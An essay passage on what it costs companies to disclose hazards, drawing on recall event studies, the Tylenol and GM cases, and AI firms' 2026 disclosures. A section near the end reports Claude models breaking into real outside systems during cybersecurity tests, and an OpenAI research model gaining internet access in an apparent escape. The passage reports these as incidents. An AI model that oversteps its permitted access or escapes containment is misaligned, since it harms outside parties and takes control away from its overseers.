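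The results for individual companies are more informative than the overall averages. On the day of recall news, Chrysler's shares fell by an average of 1.09 percent and General Motors' by only 0.06 percent. Chrysler was in danger of bankruptcy for part of the period. In 1967 and 1968, when it was healthier, its shares rose slightly on recall days. A warning probably costs a fragile company more than a strong one, so the overall averages may understate the cost to a start-up that is running out of money.

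Managers who rely on a few cases, such as one rival's terrible week after a recall, can easily misjudge what their own company would lose. In almost 40 percent of the recalls the shares did better than usual, and in 56 percent the newspaper carried other stories about the company on the same day. Marcus and Bromiley mention that Ford's financial officer had noticed the share price fall on the day a court acquitted the company over the Pinto's fuel tank, and rise after it announced a quarterly loss.

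Later evidence on cars supports the sceptics. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, Stephan's thesis on 201 American recalls from 1980 to 2016, found no statistically significant effect on share prices in the main periods studied, which covered two or five days either side of the announcement. Perhaps recalls have become so common that investors expect them. If so, the finding is less reassuring for the first AI company to issue a serious warning than for companies that do so after warnings have become common.

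In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic (2021) presents an economic model in which customers learn from a recall that the company has been careless. Its prices and value drop, then climb steadily until the next defect. Fitting the model to recall data, he estimates that reputation makes up 8.3 percent of a company's value. For the example company that would be $16.6 billion, far more than it expects to lose, but it would lose that much only if it lost its whole reputation. The estimate also depends on the model being right about why customers leave.

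### Contaminated meat and software flaws

Cars are a limited guide to hazards that could kill many people at once. Pozo and Schroeder (2015) studied American meat and poultry recalls between 1994 and 2013. The government recorded almost 1,300 recalls in that period, nearly three-quarters of them in the most serious class. The study used share prices, so it measured losses only at listed companies. Pork Business' *Meat and Poultry Recalls* reports that shares fell by an average of 0.63 percent within five days, and by 1.15 percent when the recall involved a health hazard. Larger recalls also cost more. If investors treat AI hazards similarly, the warnings that matter most to the public will be among the most expensive for shareholders.

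The closest match to the example company is a software maker with a security flaw. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007) examined 147 announcements of such flaws, mostly from the early 2000s. The maker's shares fell by an average of about 0.6 percent on the day of the announcement. They fell further if the flaw was severe, if the company was small or faced strong competition, or if it had no fix ready. An earlier version of the paper reported that shares fell no further when an outsider found the flaw than when the company did.

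That last result suggests that a software maker gains only a delay by staying silent, if somebody else will eventually find the flaw. The result about repairs gives it a financial reason to wait until the repair is ready, which is sometimes also best for users and sometimes leaves them exposed. But Telang and Wattal found the flaws they studied through newspapers and security bulletins, so their sample leaves out flaws that nobody noticed. It also included very large companies such as Microsoft, for which a single flaw was a small part of the business.

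| Announcements | Average fall in share price | Equivalent for a company worth $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 119 car recalls, 1967–83 | 0.72 percent over two days | $1.44 billion |
| 201 car recalls, 1980–2016 | No reliable fall | None |
| Meat and poultry recalls, 1994–2013 | 0.63 percent within five days | $1.26 billion |
| Those that involved a health hazard | 1.15 percent within five days | $2.3 billion |
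| 147 software flaws | 0.6 percent on the day | $1.2 billion |

Newer evidence comes from disclosures of attacks that have already happened. Since December 2023, US rules have required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. Trade groups feared that share prices would plunge. Intelligize's *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared* reports that research has found only minimal losses. This is a summary by a vendor that sells software for researching company filings, but the losses it describes are no larger than those in the older evidence.

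All these studies cover only hazards that companies announced. If companies hide the hazards that would cost them most to disclose, the studies will underestimate the average cost of a warning.

### Carmakers that wait for one another

Even a small loss can change what companies do. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, published by Notre Dame, describes research by Kaitlin Wowak, a professor there, showing that some carmakers time their recalls to limit the damage to their share price. They avoid being the first in the news with a safety problem, so recalls are delayed unnecessarily and then cluster once one company has gone first. Wowak and her colleagues studied more than 3,000 recalls over 48 years and found that the first company in a cluster suffered a stock penalty up to 67 percent larger than that of the companies that followed.

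The first company's loss can be 67 percent larger than its followers' and still be small. If the followers lose 0.3 percent of their value, the first company loses 0.5 percent. For a carmaker worth $50 billion, the difference is $100 million. Managers who wait may be right about the share price, but an extra loss of 0.2 percent doesn't excuse leaving customers in cars the company knows to be dangerous.

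### Tylenol

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that someone had filled with cyanide. Tylenol's owner, Johnson & Johnson, told people not to take the capsules and recalled about 31 million bottles, worth more than $100 million. Tylenol's share of the American painkiller market fell from about 37 percent to about 7 percent. The company brought Tylenol back that November in packaging designed to reveal tampering, and within a year the brand's share had recovered to around 30 percent.

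Shareholders did less well than the brand. The economist Mark Mitchell estimated in 1989 that they had lost $1.24 billion, about 14 percent of the company's value and roughly twelve times the value of the recalled bottles. The share price recovered quickly, as popular accounts emphasise, but American shares rose by about 11 percent in October 1982 alone, so a share that had only returned to its September price was still well behind the market.

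The Tylenol case is weak evidence for either side, whether a company lawyer cites the 14 percent to show that candour is ruinous or a safety campaigner cites the regained customers to show that it pays. Investigators had publicly linked the deaths to Tylenol before the nationwide recall, so Johnson & Johnson could not have kept the danger secret. Most of the $1.24 billion loss came from the poisonings, and the company would have lost that money, and probably more, if it had gone on selling the capsules. The recall may therefore have cost the company nothing compared with staying silent.

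Johnson & Johnson was also the victim of a crime, and better packaging largely solved the problem, though the company stopped selling non-prescription medicines in capsules after another woman died from a poisoned capsule in 1986. Customers may be slower to forgive a company that created the hazard, or that can't explain why the hazard won't recur.

### General Motors' ignition switches

General Motors delayed warning drivers about a faulty ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. The switch could slip out of position while someone was driving, which turned off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's engineers knew by 2005 that the switch could slip, but the company rejected a change that would have added about a dollar to the cost of each car. According to an investigation GM later commissioned, staff treated the stalling for years as an inconvenience and didn't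 connect it with the airbags. But GM admitted that some of its employees understood the danger by the spring of 2012, and it didn't start recalling the cars until February 2014. The recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars.

| What GM paid | Amount | Did silence cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation fund, which accepted claims for 124 deaths | $595 million | Partly, because an earlier recall would have prevented some of the crashes |
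| Settlement of other injury claims | $275 million | Partly, for the same reason |
| Settlement of federal criminal charges | $900 million | Yes |
| Fine for reporting the defect late | $35 million | Yes |
| Settlement with shareholders | $300 million | Yes |

These payments come to about $2.1 billion, nearly 4 percent of what GM was worth when the recall began. At least $1.2 billion of that was for hiding or delaying the news, not for the switch itself. GM also lost a legal defence by staying silent. Its 2009 bankruptcy would normally have protected the new GM from many claims about the old GM's cars. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to apply that protection to many of the ignition-switch claims, because GM hadn't told the owners about the defect and they had been unable to object during the bankruptcy.

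The people who paid for a warning weren't always those who owned the company while it stayed silent about the hazard. The old GM's shareholders had lost nearly everything in its bankruptcy. The US government, which then became the largest shareholder, sold its last shares in December 2013, two months before the recall.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "corporate indifference" to describe companies accepting known risks because profits are at stake, and they expect it to make every kind of AI risk worse. GM's case suggests that indifference can be expensive, but it can't show that silence usually costs more than a warning. We know about GM because its secret came out, and companies that keep theirs never appear in a table like this one. If an early warning would have cost GM $500 million, and its managers saw less than about a 24 percent chance of paying $2.1 billion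 later, silence would have looked cheaper on average. The Michigan hospitals whose liability costs fell after they began admitting errors are better evidence that candour can save money, because we can at least compare the same organisation before and after.

### Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's pauses

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

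Nobody can do an event study of these disclosures because Anthropic's shares weren't yet trading, so the next best evidence is its revenue. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion from July to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed to about 47 percent, from about 144 percent the quarter before.

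Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $11 billion less than the roughly $28 billion it would have reached if it had kept growing at 144 percent. It would be absurd to attribute the whole gap to the company's candour, because hardly any company of that size more than doubles its sales every quarter, and growth could have slowed for many other reasons. The company also went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, but it blamed this mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

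The figures show that customers didn't desert Anthropic in large numbers, but they can't rule out a loss as large as the example company's. Its $400 million in lost sales would be a little over 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter, too little to notice in a figure that grew by almost half. Many business customers also sign contracts that last longer than a quarter, so some who wanted to leave couldn't have done so by the end of September. Customers who wanted a company with a clean record would have had trouble finding one, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all had similar incidents that summer. A company that is alone in disclosing a hazard might lose more.

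Investors weren't deterred either. They valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading, after it had disclosed the incidents. But nobody could tell from a newly listed company's share price whether it would have been worth 1 percent more, or $15 billion, without that summer's incidents and disclosures.

The cost of OpenAI's pauses is even harder to estimate. In August 2026 it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, and from 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI didn't estimate how much its September pause set it back against competitors. Revenue can't be used to measure this, because customers pay for existing models, while a pause in training delays the next one. The effect would appear months afterwards, as a delayed release or a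 slightly weaker model, and would be hard to separate from the effects of everything else that had changed by then.

As a rough guess, at the example company's rate of $300 million per month of lead, the eleven-day pause would have cost about $110 million. That assumes all progress stopped and no rival paused, and either assumption may be false. It also leaves out any losses the pause may have prevented. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a second escape could easily have set OpenAI's work back by more than eleven days.

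### What large companies say about AI risk

Most large companies don't publicly acknowledge any AI risk, even though doing so seems to cost little. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, estimate that 62 percent of the world's 1,000 largest companies acknowledge none, though given the sample size the true figure is probably between 54 and 70 percent. Among the 100 largest it was 32 percent. They studied all of the 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, and searched 539 annual reports and other documents for any of 24 risks. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't say what it was doing about it.

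The 13 companies among the 100 largest that build general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, acknowledged an average of 8.1 risks, compared with 2.9 for all 100. Eleven of the 13 mentioned discrimination by AI systems, but only two mentioned misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values. None of the 100 acknowledged the risk of developers racing one another at the expense of safety, which experts rated among the most severe. Companies that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it.

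This silence isn't evidence that speaking hurts a company. A food company may say nothing about AI because it has hardly thought about it, and Saeri and colleagues point out that a company can manage a risk well without mentioning it. Their study also covered only listed companies, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic. Both discuss misalignment often, and Anthropic's sales grew about twelvefold in a year while it did so. General statements about risk seem compatible with rapid growth, but they are much easier to make than an announcement that attackers can use the current model to disable hospital software.

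Saeri and colleagues think companies that disclose AI risks get little credit and may even attract criticism, because disclosure isn't yet normal. The carmakers that wait for a rival to go first have the same worry. Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a common set of AI risks, plus others that depend on their industry and role in AI. Investors would then have less reason to punish a company for naming a danger, since its rivals would have to name theirs too.
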